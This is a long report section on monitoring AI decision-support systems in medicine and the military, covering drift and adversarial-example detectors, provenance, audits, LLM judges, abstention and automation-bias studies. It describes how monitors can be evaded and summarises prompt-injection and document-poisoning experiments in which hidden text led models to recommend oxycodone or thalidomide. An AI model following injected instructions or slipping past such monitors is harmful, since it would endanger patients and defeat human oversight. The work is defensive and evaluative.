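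The search would take far too long to be practical, but the result is still useful for testing whether a detector's reported performance is believable. Tramèr points to evidence that lack of data limits robust classifiers more than lack of computing power, so allowing an impractically slow search shouldn't make a breakthrough much easier. Of 14 published detectors, 12 had reported results that implied a classifier far better than any that existed. Later tests completely broke many of these detectors.

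Recent detectors do better, though they still miss most attacks. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, trained a second model to check the first model's answers, repeatedly showing it attacks designed to fool both. The table gives the share of successful attacks that each detector caught while also rejecting about 5% of ordinary images. Each attack targeted the detector being tested.

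| Images | Four older detectors | New detector, type of attack used in training | New detector, different type of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0–0.6% | 39% | 3% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0–2.4% | 42% | 2% |
| Larger photographs (STL-10) | 0–0.2% | 47% | 62% |

The older detectors rejected attacks less often than ordinary images because the altered images looked more normal by their measures. The new detector also rejected attacks less often than ordinary images on two of the three datasets when the type of attack changed. It was trained on attacks that limited how much each pixel could change, while the different type limited the total change across the image. The new detector's 39–47% is an improvement, but an adversary who can choose the type of attack would choose one the detector wasn't trained to catch.

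Replacing a classifier can also disable its detector. Many detectors use a classifier's internal signals, and these can differ considerably between two classifiers that do the same job. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) adapts an existing detector to a new classifier. This worked better overall than training a new detector, but training from scratch remained competitive when there was very little data.

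### Attacks on shift detectors

Detectors of unfamiliar inputs have similar weaknesses. *HALO* (2025) uses a small simulated example to show that training a classifier to withstand attacks doesn't automatically protect its detector of unfamiliar inputs. An adversary can make unfamiliar inputs look familiar or familiar ones look unfamiliar, and *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) finds that some existing detectors withstand one of these attacks but not the other. Both matter because an adversary who can't hide from a monitor may be able to set off so many false alarms that people stop paying attention to it.

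Monitors that compare batches of data have blind spots that depend on which batches they compare. In *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024) worked out which changes several common designs can never detect, even with unlimited data. For example, a monitor that compares each week with the previous one can't detect a pattern that repeats every week. In their tests on artificial data, a monitor based on maximum mean discrepancy missed the changes they predicted it would miss, with one exception.

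The same blind spot can be useful. On data from a water network, monitors with one-day windows raised alarms at weekends, when people use water differently, while those with one-week windows did not and mainly detected a leak. But an adversary who knows the length of the window could make changes that fit it. Running several monitors with different windows is a reasonable defence, because all of them would have to miss a change for it to go undetected.

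*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) studies an attacker who must fool both a classifier and a drift detector. The classifier labels programs as malicious or harmless. The drift detector picks the 500 most unfamiliar programs out of a few thousand for a person to inspect. The attacker knows 10% of the training data and uses it to build imitations of the defender's models.

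The classifier alone mistook between 71% and 100% of the altered malware for harmless software, depending on the dataset and the size of the changes. When a drift detector called CADE was added, increasing the size of the changes beyond a certain point made them less effective, because the altered programs no longer resembled anything in the training data. Another detector, Transcendent, was much easier to fool when it used the internal signals of a model like the classifier than when it used a different kind of model. This suggests that a monitor should share as little as possible with the system it checks.

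### How much do real attackers know?

Many of these experiments give attackers more knowledge than they would have in practice. Laboratory attackers often have a complete copy of the model, which lets them compute gradients, or how each small change to an input will affect the output. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) cites earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues, who concluded that "Real attackers don't compute gradients."

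*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same case about software that detects network intrusions. Outsiders can't see inside the model and usually can't send it test inputs. The paper also cites Apruzzese and colleagues, who found no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such software. On this view, expensive defences against gradient-based attacks bring little benefit.

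*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed published cases of supposedly real-world attacks. In some, academics carried out the attack without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to. In others, the attack wouldn't have achieved a real attacker's goals, or ordinary security measures would have largely dealt with it. The National Academies likewise expect ordinary intrusions to be the more likely threat. Someone who has broken into a network can alter the data, the model or the output directly, and doesn't need a subtle adversarial example.

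This argument is convincing about gradients, but it doesn't show that deception is rare or difficult. Building a wooden decoy of a rocket launcher requires no knowledge of the enemy's software. *A No-Defense Defense* itself describes simple changes made without any knowledge of the model as the most practical attacks. Partial knowledge can also be enough, since the attacker in Yang and colleagues' experiments knew only a tenth of the training data. And states can learn more than criminals can, through means such as spies and captured equipment.

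The lack of known cases is also weaker evidence in war than in business, because a successful deception may look like an ordinary mistake and armed forces have good reasons not to publicise one. Still, most organisations should secure the network and check for decoys before buying a detector of adversarial examples.

### What each defence forces an adversary to control

Independent sensors force an adversary to control several sources at once. The sources are independent only if no single action can fool them all. Ten satellite-navigation receivers count as one source because a spoofer can fool them all with the same false signal. An inertial system, which tracks movement by measuring acceleration and rotation, doesn't use that signal. A decoy that fools a camera may fail against radar or a heat sensor, although manufacturers also sell inflatable decoys that imitate radar and heat signatures.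 In medicine, a patient who invents symptoms to obtain opioids controls what the doctor hears but not the pharmacy's records.

The evidence for using independent sources is better than for most other defences. The mathematics of false data injection shows exactly how many sensors an adversary needs to compromise under given conditions, and in Odesa, webcams served as a separate source that exposed false data. How often independent sensors expose decoys in combat is much less clear.

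Provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from, when someone collected it and who has changed it. A camera can attach a digital signature to each image so that software can detect any later alteration. To deceive the system, an adversary must then control the camera, steal its signing key or stage the scene. A photograph of a wooden decoy launcher can be genuine and correctly signed, so provenance checks work against corrupted databases but not against decoys. Provenance can also show that five reports come from the same sighting, which stops fusion software from counting them as independent evidence.

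Protected reference data is a copy that an adversary can't easily reach, such as one stored offline. Comparing a live target database with the copy would reveal any unauthorised change. To avoid detection, the adversary would have to alter both or insert the false entry before the copy was made. Monitors' baseline data also needs this protection. If an adversary can gradually change the baseline for a KS or MMD test, the test will compare false data with false data and find no difference. The best evidence comes from the power-grid work, which proves that enough protected meters rule out hidden errors. That proof assumes the protected readings are correct, so it doesn't cover an outdated reference copy.

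Randomised audits prevent an adversary from knowing which records analysts will check. If the audits followed a fixed schedule, the adversary could alter an entry just after its review. Suppose the adversary has altered 100 of the 10,000 entries in a database. If analysts recheck 300 entries at random, they have a 95% chance of checking at least one altered entry (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If only one entry has been altered, the chance is 3%. Random audits therefore limit large-scale corruption but offer little protection against a deception about a single target. To guard against that, analysts would have to check every target before a strike.

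The analysts also need evidence that the adversary doesn't control. A second photograph from the same angle would probably reinforce the mistaken belief that the wooden launcher is real. The case for both provenance and random audits rests mostly on reasoning like this, and field trials of either in decision support seem to be scarce.

In red-teaming, testers act as the adversary and try to fool the system, so a real adversary has to find a weakness they missed. There is strong evidence that red-teaming finds weaknesses. Carlini and Wagner did much the same to ten published detectors, and all ten were weaker than their designers had thought. The National Academies recommend red-teaming monitors too, by planting a simulated backdoor and checking that the monitor detects when the model starts to fail.

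Passing such a test is much weaker evidence, because it shows only that one team of attackers failed with the time and methods it had. The result also becomes outdated as attackers learn, so testing has to continue after deployment. Each new round should include attacks designed for the current monitor, since old attacks would mostly test tricks that attackers have reason to abandon.

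## What changes when decision support is built on a language model?

A language model takes in a passage of text, called the prompt, and writes a reply one fragment at a time. In decision support it often summarises documents, as Claude does within Maven. The monitors in the earlier sections are mostly designed for a fixed set of inputs, such as ages, blood pressures or pixels, which open text doesn't have. Users may also start asking about new subjects without anything being wrong. Software can turn text into numbers and run a shift test on them, but deleting the word "not" from a medical note can reverse its meaning while barely changing the numbers.

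Many systems also add documents to the prompt. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a library for passages related to the user's question and pastes them in before the model answers, so anyone who can edit the library can influence the answers. *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) describes a retrieval-augmented system for air force analysts, who compare images with technical manuals that can run to hundreds of pages.

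A language model receives instructions and data in the same stream of text, so it can obey a sentence that it was only supposed to summarise. A conventional risk model can't treat a blood pressure reading as a command. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* uses the term prompt injection for attacks in which someone supplies input that the model treats as instructions rather than data.

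A language model usually picks each fragment of text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different replies. If a summary leaves out an allergy in one run in 20, a single test has a 95% chance of missing the problem.

### False details accepted as fact

Researchers can test a model by planting one false detail in an ordinary medical case and checking whether the model repeats it. *Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026) summarises an early experiment of this kind, which collected 5,400 outputs from six models. With no special instructions, the models repeated or elaborated on the false detail in 50% to 83% of outputs.

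In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) ran the test on GPT-5. It accepted the false detail in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for the older GPT-4o. With one added instruction designed to prevent this, GPT-5's rate fell to under 8%. The model could apparently recognise most of the false details but didn't check for them unless instructed to.

A larger study in The Lancet Digital Health planted false recommendations in real hospital discharge notes. Mount Sinai's press release *Can Medical AI Lie?* reports that one note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, and that several models accepted this advice. The press release says the study covered nine models and more than a million prompts, while a commentary posted by the University of Nebraska Medical Center says 20 models and 3.4 million prompts. Reuters' *Medical misinformation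 more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that the models accepted errors in discharge notes more often than errors in social media posts. This is a problem for hospitals because their systems mostly read clinical notes.

Telling a model to look for errors may make it doubt things that are true. Lavinda's small pilot, run on the free version of ChatGPT in July 2026, included one sound set of chemistry results and five with a planted error. When asked neutrally to evaluate the results, the model caught three of the five errors. It found the other two after the user said that a teaching assistant thought something was wrong, without saying what. But the model also raised speculative concerns about the sound results. In one case it noticed that a unit was wrong but kept a conclusion that depended on the mistake. Six conversations are far too few to estimate rates,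 but they show why a test needs sound cases as well as faulty ones, and separate scores for noticing an error and correcting it.

### Poisoned documents

In *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models a choice between an authentic medical guideline and a version with a single harmful or suspicious change. Each model made this choice for 500 patient cases. Across all 10,500 choices, the models picked the altered version 40.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

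| Change to the guideline | How often models chose the altered version |
|---|---|
| Drug warning removed | 62% |
| Allergy information removed | 55% |
| Contraindication removed | 55% |
| Dose changed | 54% |
| Wrong patient group | 50% |
| False endorsement added | 47% |
| Recommendation reversed | 44% |
| Instruction to prefer this document added | 44% |
| False citation added | 39% |
| Version marked as archived | 12% |

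The counts behind these percentages add up to about 12,000 choices rather than 10,500, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the pattern is still informative. Models usually rejected a document that was marked as out of date, but this helps against stale data only if someone has added the mark. They did worst when a safety warning was missing. In two-thirds of the wrong choices, the model's explanation described the two versions as equivalent, although an ordinary program that compares texts line by line would have found the difference.

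The order of the documents mattered more than their content. Models chose whichever version came first about 73% of the time. They were right in 82% of cases when the authentic version came first and in 37% when it came second. A model that ignored the content and picked the first document 73% of the time would be right 73% and 27% of the time in those two cases, so reading the guidelines raised accuracy by only about ten percentage points.

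The models' stated confidence did little to distinguish right choices from wrong ones. It averaged 0.75 for right choices and 0.65 for wrong ones, and for 19 of the 21 models the difference was not statistically significant. Real systems rarely present an authentic document beside an altered copy, so the 40.6% figure isn't an estimate of how often poisoning would succeed in a hospital. If the library held only the altered copy, the model would have nothing to compare it with, which would probably make the change even harder to notice.

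### Instructions hidden in data

An attacker can also place instructions in a web page or clinical note that the system may later retrieve. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* describes this as often more pressing than poisoned training data for systems that retrieve documents. It recommends checking the provenance of retrieved material and sandboxing the model to limit what it can do if an instruction gets through.

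In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) tested 12 scenarios in which hidden text pushed a model towards unsafe advice, such as oxycodone for a tension headache. Some of the text cited invented studies or guidelines. The researchers ran each scenario three times on three small commercial models, with and without the hidden text.

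The models made the unsafe recommendation in 102 of the 108 dialogues with hidden text and in 4 of the 108 without it. When hidden text was present, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite made the recommendation every time, and Claude 3 Haiku made it in 30 of 36 dialogues. Two turns later, after the simulated patient had asked about safety, the recommendation persisted in 75 of the 108 dialogues with hidden text.

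Lee and colleagues then tried a refined attack on three flagship models, using a scenario in which a pregnant woman asks for help with nausea. The hidden text promoted thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug in all five runs, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in four of five. Five runs give only a rough estimate of the success rate, since a model that recommended the drug 55% of the time would still have a 5% chance of doing so in all five.

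The attack on the flagship models also assumed malicious code in the user's browser that could rewrite the question before it reached the model. Such code could probably change the answer on the screen too, without having to manipulate the model. Injection matters more when the attacker controls only a document. In the guideline experiment, where the attacker could change only a document, adding an instruction worked less well than removing a drug warning. Some models may have been less likely to follow the instruction because it openly told them to override other documents.

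### Contradictory and incomplete reports

A summary can read just as smoothly when the reports behind it conflict or have gaps. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 military scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. Each model proposed a course of action and was scored from 0 to 1 on its choice of targets, allocation of forces, timing and protection of its own side. The researchers then deleted some sentences from the scenarios, or replaced some details with conflicting reports from apparently credible sources.

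| Information given to Claude Opus 4.6, the best model | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0.84 |
| 20% missing | 0.82 |
| 40% missing | 0.74 |
| 60% missing | 0.52 |
| 40% contradictory | 0.48 |

Contradictory information did much more damage than the same amount of missing information. Li and colleagues report that models tended to pick one version of events and ignore the other. When facts about terrain and nearby civilians were missing but troop numbers remained, models often just compared the numbers. They did not consistently become more cautious or ask for clarification.

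The scores alone can't show that the models were overconfident. The scoring guide gives no points for asking a question or admitting doubt, so a sensible request for more information might also have scored badly. Any planner would do worse with 60% of the sentences missing, and the experiment had no human planners for comparison. The researchers' reading of the replies is better evidence. They found that the replies left out the conflict between sources, so a commander who read only the summary would not know the sources had disagreed.

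GPT-4, now an old model, omitted information from 47% of its summaries of 100 emergency visits and invented content in 42%, according to *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*. Most of the errors had little potential for harm. In intelligence work, *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) describes a test in which no model wrote acceptable reports on who was behind a cyberattack in complex cases. The models' weaknesses included telling apart groups with similar methods and conveying how confident the reader should be. The review also found no paper that measured whether AI-assisted intelligence led to better decisions.

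### Have newer models improved?

Evidence on whether newer models handle deceptive inputs better is mixed. GPT-5 accepted planted details more often than GPT-4o did. Claude 3 Haiku refused to recommend thalidomide in all three runs, while the newer Claude 4.5 Sonnet recommended it in four out of five. The two Claude results aren't comparable, however, because the attack on Sonnet was stronger.

Model size and reasoning seem to help. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* reports that larger models in the discharge-note study tended to be less susceptible, with exceptions. In the guideline experiment, three models that reason at length before answering picked the authentic version 71% of the time, compared with 57% for the others. Even the best of the three was right less than half the time when the change was a missing warning or a wrong dose.

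Most of these experiments used models released in early 2026 or earlier. Their successors are considerably more capable, so the exact rates are probably out of date. But GPT-5 was also more capable than GPT-4o, and a hospital or military command would be unwise to assume, without testing, that a new model no longer has the problem.

### Fixed test cases, run every day

One test is to run a fixed set of cases with known answers through the live system every day. The inputs never change, so a change in the results must come from the model, its instructions, the retrieval software or chance. This makes fixed cases a good way to detect that a vendor has replaced the model. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) argue in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that generative models change too often for the Pentagon to test them once and then rely on the result.

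Repeating the same cases also reduces random variation. Suppose a system fails 10 out of 200 cases on an average day. If the 200 cases were a new random sample each day, the number of failures would have a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 3.1. If the cases are fixed, and the system always passes 180 of them and fails each of the other 20 half the time, the average is still 10 but the standard deviation is √(20 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 2.2. A day with 17 failures is then 3.1 standard deviations above the average instead of 2.3, which is much stronger evidence of a change.

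Test cases whose correct answers are certain can be easy to write. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (Allaf and Ozcan, 2026) uses 100 orthodontic questions, 45 of which name something that doesn't exist, so any substantive description of it must be wrong. The paper also grades errors by severity, since an invented citation and an invented treatment protocol could lead a clinician to do very different things. A good test set would also include sound cases, conflicting reports, documents with missing warnings, and the same pair of documents in both orders.

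Fixed test cases can't reveal a poisoned document in today's library unless the system retrieves it for one of those cases. They can also miss damage to the model. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes an experiment by Alber and colleagues, who replaced 0.001% of a model's training data with medical misinformation. Harmful answers rose by 4.8%, but scores on standard benchmarks stayed the same. Regularly adding new cases makes such gaps less likely, and keeping some of the old ones allows results to be compared over time.

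### Checking claims against their sources

Software can check each claim in a summary against the document it came from. The simplest version checks only numbers. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a bedside system that rejects any summary containing a number it can't trace to the prompt. As the paper acknowledges, this limits invention but not misinterpretation. If a patient's potassium is 3.1, which is low, the sentence "potassium is high at 3.1" would pass.

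Checking the meaning of an output takes longer. The same paper reports that another system cut its rate of invented content from about 10% to 3% by checking clinical claims with web searches, but answers took three to five times as long. That delay may be acceptable for a discharge letter but too long for an alarm.

Published success rates for such checks may also be too high. *MedFabric* (2026) points out that common medical test sets pair true statements written by people with false ones written by language models, so a detector can tell them apart by style. It also argues that tests make the task easier by giving the detector the correct reference passage, which a deployed system may not have.

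Even a perfect check of a claim against its source shows only that the two match. If a model had summarised the Minab database entry as "military building" and cited the entry, the citation would have been accurate even though the building was a school.

### Repeated sampling

A system can run the same prompt several times and flag answers that differ. If a model invents a diagnosis in 30% of runs and the runs are independent, five runs will disagree 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵ − 0.3⁵), so this check would usually catch the error.

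Repeating the same prompt is much less effective at catching errors that come from the input, such as planted or outdated information, than at catching random mistakes. If a false detail in a patient's notes misleads the model in 95% of runs, five runs will disagree only 23% of the time, and a majority vote will almost always choose the wrong answer. Changing the prompt between runs, for example by reversing the order of the documents, would expose some errors that identical runs repeat.

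Many systems also deliberately reduce the randomness. The bedside system uses a low "temperature", the setting that controls randomness, to make its wording more consistent. Runs then agree more often, whether or not their answers are right.

### A second model as judge

People can't read every output of a busy system, so some developers use a second model to grade the first model's outputs. Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues reported on asked how to combine these model graders with human reviewers, and the question remains open.

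In *WARBENCH*, Li and colleagues had five models act as judges of whether 27 proposed military actions were lawful, and compared their verdicts with those of human experts. The models agreed with the experts 88.9% of the time when they followed a checklist written by military lawyers, and 71.1% of the time without it. The published percentages imply that 14 of the 27 actions were unlawful, and that the models missed an average of 16% of these with the checklist and 37% without it. A checklist seems worth writing, though the sample is small.

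Adding another judge helps only as far as the judges make different mistakes. Suppose two models each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss the same error 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of the time. If they always miss the same errors, the second adds nothing and the joint rate stays at 10%. In general, when each model misses a share m of errors and the correlation between their misses is ρ,

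joint miss rate = m² + ρ × m(1 − m)

With m = 0.10 and ρ = 0.5, the joint rate is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5%. Out of 1,000 errors, the pair would miss 55, compared with 10 if their misses were independent.

A team can plant errors to measure whether two models tend to miss the same ones. If each model misses 20 of 200 planted errors, about two (1%) should get past both if their misses are independent. If 11 get past both, the joint rate is 5.5%. In *WARBENCH*, pairs of judges agreed 87% of the time, compared with about 82% expected if their mistakes were independent at their measured accuracy. That suggests shared mistakes, but 27 cases are too few to be sure. The three models that scored the main experiment were also among the nine it tested, so a judge could be grading its own answers or those of a model that makes the same mistakes.

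All 21 models in the guideline experiment favoured the first document, which is a reason to expect different models to share mistakes. Suppose two average models choose separately between the same two guidelines, and their errors are independent apart from this bias. If both receive the documents in the same random order, both pick the altered version about 22% of the time. If the second model receives them in reverse order, this falls to about 11% (0.63 × 0.18). Reversing the order halves the joint error rate without extra work or a better model. If both documents were poisoned, reversing the order would not help, and the second model would need a protected reference copy.

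## What should happen when an output may be wrong, and do operators catch the errors?

A monitor is useful only if something changes when it raises an alarm. The responses below are ordered from mild to severe and illustrated with the earlier example of a truck that may be a rocket launcher.

| Response | Example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | The screen notes that the map data is three years old | Users may ignore the note |
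| Wider uncertainty | The screen shows "60–95% launcher" instead of "90% launcher" | The answer is less useful |
| Abstention | The system leaves this truck unclassified and sends the image to an analyst | The analyst's time |
| Fallback | Analysts or older software classify every truck | Slower and perhaps less accurate work |
| Shutdown | Nobody gets recommendations until engineers find the fault | The loss of every correct output too |

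The right response depends partly on how many inputs are affected. The system can abstain on a few doubtful cases, but a fault that affects most inputs calls for a fallback. A shutdown is easier to justify if an adversary may have tampered with the data, because the inputs that look sound may be the falsified ones.

### When to abstain

Suppose an error costs 100 units and a manual review costs 5. If p is the chance that an output is wrong, using the output without review costs 100p on average. Review is cheaper when 100p > 5, so the system should abstain and send the case for review when p exceeds 5%. In general, the threshold is the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error.

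Suppose an uncaught error costs 100 units, and a review costs 5 and catches every error. If 900 outputs each have a 2% chance of error and another 100 each have a 20% chance, using them all without review costs 900 × 2 + 100 × 20 = 3,800 units on average. Reviewing them all costs 5,000, and reviewing only the riskier 100 costs 1,800 + 500 = 2,300 on average.

This assumes that reviewers are always right. If they are wrong with probability r, the expected loss from a review is 5 + 100r, and the threshold rises to 5% + r. With reviewers who are wrong 10% of the time, the system should abstain only when its output has more than a 15% chance of being wrong. The threshold also depends on the type of error. Striking a school is far worse than missing one launcher, so a recommendation to strike should need much stronger evidence than a recommendation to keep watching.

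The rule also assumes that people decide as well after an abstention as they would with no AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on 259 US clinicians. They read cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure, who could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of the three. Each clinician worked through three cases without AI, then six with it. One group saw every prediction, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of predictions likely to mislead.

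On the conditions that the AI got wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw the wrong prediction. Accuracy partly recovered when the AI abstained and clinicians saw a message saying so instead of the prediction. However, clinicians who saw this message left significantly more patients untreated than clinicians working without AI did. They may have taken the abstention as a hint that the condition was absent, even though each had ticked a box confirming that abstention did not imply this.

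The experiment also gave abstention an unrealistic advantage. Jabbour and colleagues used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, so the system hid every wrong one. A real system has to estimate which of its outputs are wrong.

### When bad inputs leave confidence high

Most systems base that estimate on the model's own confidence, which can stay high when the inputs are bad. Suppose a model reports 98% confidence on each of 1,000 outputs, but a fault in the data makes 30% of them wrong. The estimated chance of error is then 2%, so the rule never abstains. At that rate, 20 errors would cost 2,000 units, but the 300 actual errors cost 30,000. Reviewing all 1,000 outputs would have cost 5,000.

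A lower threshold wouldn't solve this, because the bad outputs look just like good ones. The system needs a second reason to abstain that doesn't depend on confidence, such as two sensors that disagree or a target entry that nobody has verified for a year.

### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers that should contain the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The most common version works as follows:

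1. Take some labelled cases that the model didn't train on, say 99 images of vehicles.
2. Give each image a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer. A high score means that the model did badly.
3. Sort the scores from low to high and find the 90th, since 90% of (99 + 1) is 90. Suppose it is 0.80.
4. For a new image, include every answer whose score would be 0.80 or less, which means every answer with a probability of at least 20%.

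If the model gives a truck a 55% chance of being a launcher, 30% of being a fuel tanker and 15% of being a farm truck, the set is {launcher, tanker}. For a clearer image with a 95% chance of a launcher, the set is {launcher}. A team could have the system give a recommendation when the set has one answer and abstain when it has several.

The guarantee comes from ranking the scores. If the new image is like the other 99, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, though a poor model will produce large sets. But the new case must be exchangeable with the old ones, and *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls violations of this assumption "all too common".

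*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) shows that the guarantee can fail badly. It tested models that predict chronic kidney disease, using sets meant to contain the correct answer 90% of the time. On data like the original, the sets contained it up to 97% of the time, but on patients from a different hospital database, they contained it only 22–25% of the time. Two of the models still gave a single answer for at least 99% of these patients, and that answer was wrong for about three-quarters of them. A system that used either model and abstained only when a set held several answers would almost never have abstained.

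The paper suggests that operators could treat such a fall as an immediate signal of trouble. But they can't measure how often the sets contain the correct answer until they have the correct answers, which may arrive late or never.

*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) points out that the guarantee can also fail when a disease becomes more or less common. The 90% is an average over all patients. Suppose the sets contain the correct answer for 95% of healthy patients and 45% of sick ones. If 10% of patients are sick, the average is 90%. If 30% are sick, it falls to 80%. The paper recommends reweighting the labelled cases to match the expected mix of patients, which works only if the hospital knows the mix.

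Other repairs produce larger sets. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examined data from the COVID-19 period and found that the sets contained the correct answer between 12% and 100% of the time. A method that keeps adjusting the sets in response to recent errors brought the average back to its target but made the sets much less informative. In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) used the model's own guesses in place of missing labels. This reduced the loss on three image collections, again with larger sets. Larger sets often reflect real uncertainty about unfamiliar cases, but they also leave more of the work to people.

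### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 1% are bad. A monitor detects 90% of the bad ones and raises false alarms on 5% of the good ones.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good outputs | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, about 15%, are real. An operator who finds that most alarms are false may well stop checking them, and this may be part of why commanders bypassed the database warnings before Minab.

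Ignoring the alarms would be a mistake under the cost rule, because a 15% chance of error is three times the 5% threshold. Reviewing all 585 alarms costs 2,925 units and, if the reviewers are right, prevents 90 errors that would have cost 9,000 units. Telling operators in advance that most alarms will be false but still worth checking would help.

Reducing false alarms would help more than improving detection. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9%. A second check on the 585 flagged outputs would also help. If it had the same error rates as the first check and made independent mistakes, about 106 alarms would remain, of which 81 (77%) would be real, but it would miss 9 errors that the first check caught.

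### Experiments with wrong advice

Several experiments have planted wrong advice to test whether people catch a bad output without an alarm. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

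| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced groups made fewer errors after a wrong suggestion, but even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* also found that experts were less likely to follow incorrect advice.

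Training people to use AI doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

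The physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. If the three sound recommendations had the same effect in both groups, the flawed advice lowered scores on the other three cases by about 28 points. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician. Because everyone had taken the course, the trial can't show how much worse untrained physicians would have done.

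People and AI systems make some of the same mistakes, so some agreement with wrong advice isn't automation bias. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured this directly in 260 voice consultations that 13 Spanish family doctors held with simulated patients. An AI assistant suggested diagnoses in every consultation, but the doctors saw them in only about half.

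When the AI was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched its error in 57% of cases if they could see its suggestion and in 40% if they couldn't. With so few cases, this 17-point difference could be due to chance. The assistant also raised from 62% to 75% the share of consultations in which one of the doctor's top three diagnoses was correct. The assistant's maker is among the study's listed affiliations, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

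Results from simulations may also overstate the problem in ordinary care. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of physicians who did and didn't receive a chatbot's report before seeing real patients. A classifier could hardly distinguish the two sets of notes, which suggests the physicians weren't copying the report. But the trial didn't plant errors in the reports, so it didn't test whether physicians would catch them.

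### Aircraft identification and national security

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on a military task, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, and whether the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing.

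People with a little background in AI relied on it most. After adjustment for other factors, the chance of changing an answer on AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. A brief introduction to AI might therefore make operators trust it more without making them better at spotting errors.

Changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake, however, since half of the advice was right. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing loses little by switching to another guess, so the experiment is a better measure of reliance on AI than of harm.

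In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the first study. Across all trials with AI advice, right or wrong, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% and the public in 9.0%. In trials where the AI was wrong, the adjusted rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public.

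Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training may explain the gap, but the comparison can't establish this. The cadets were already better at the task, getting 77% of practice rounds right compared with 52% for the public, although the gap remained after adjustment for practice scores. They also took part three years later, when AI was more familiar. And they were students answering a survey for a small course credit, while officers in combat face fatigue and pressure from superiors.

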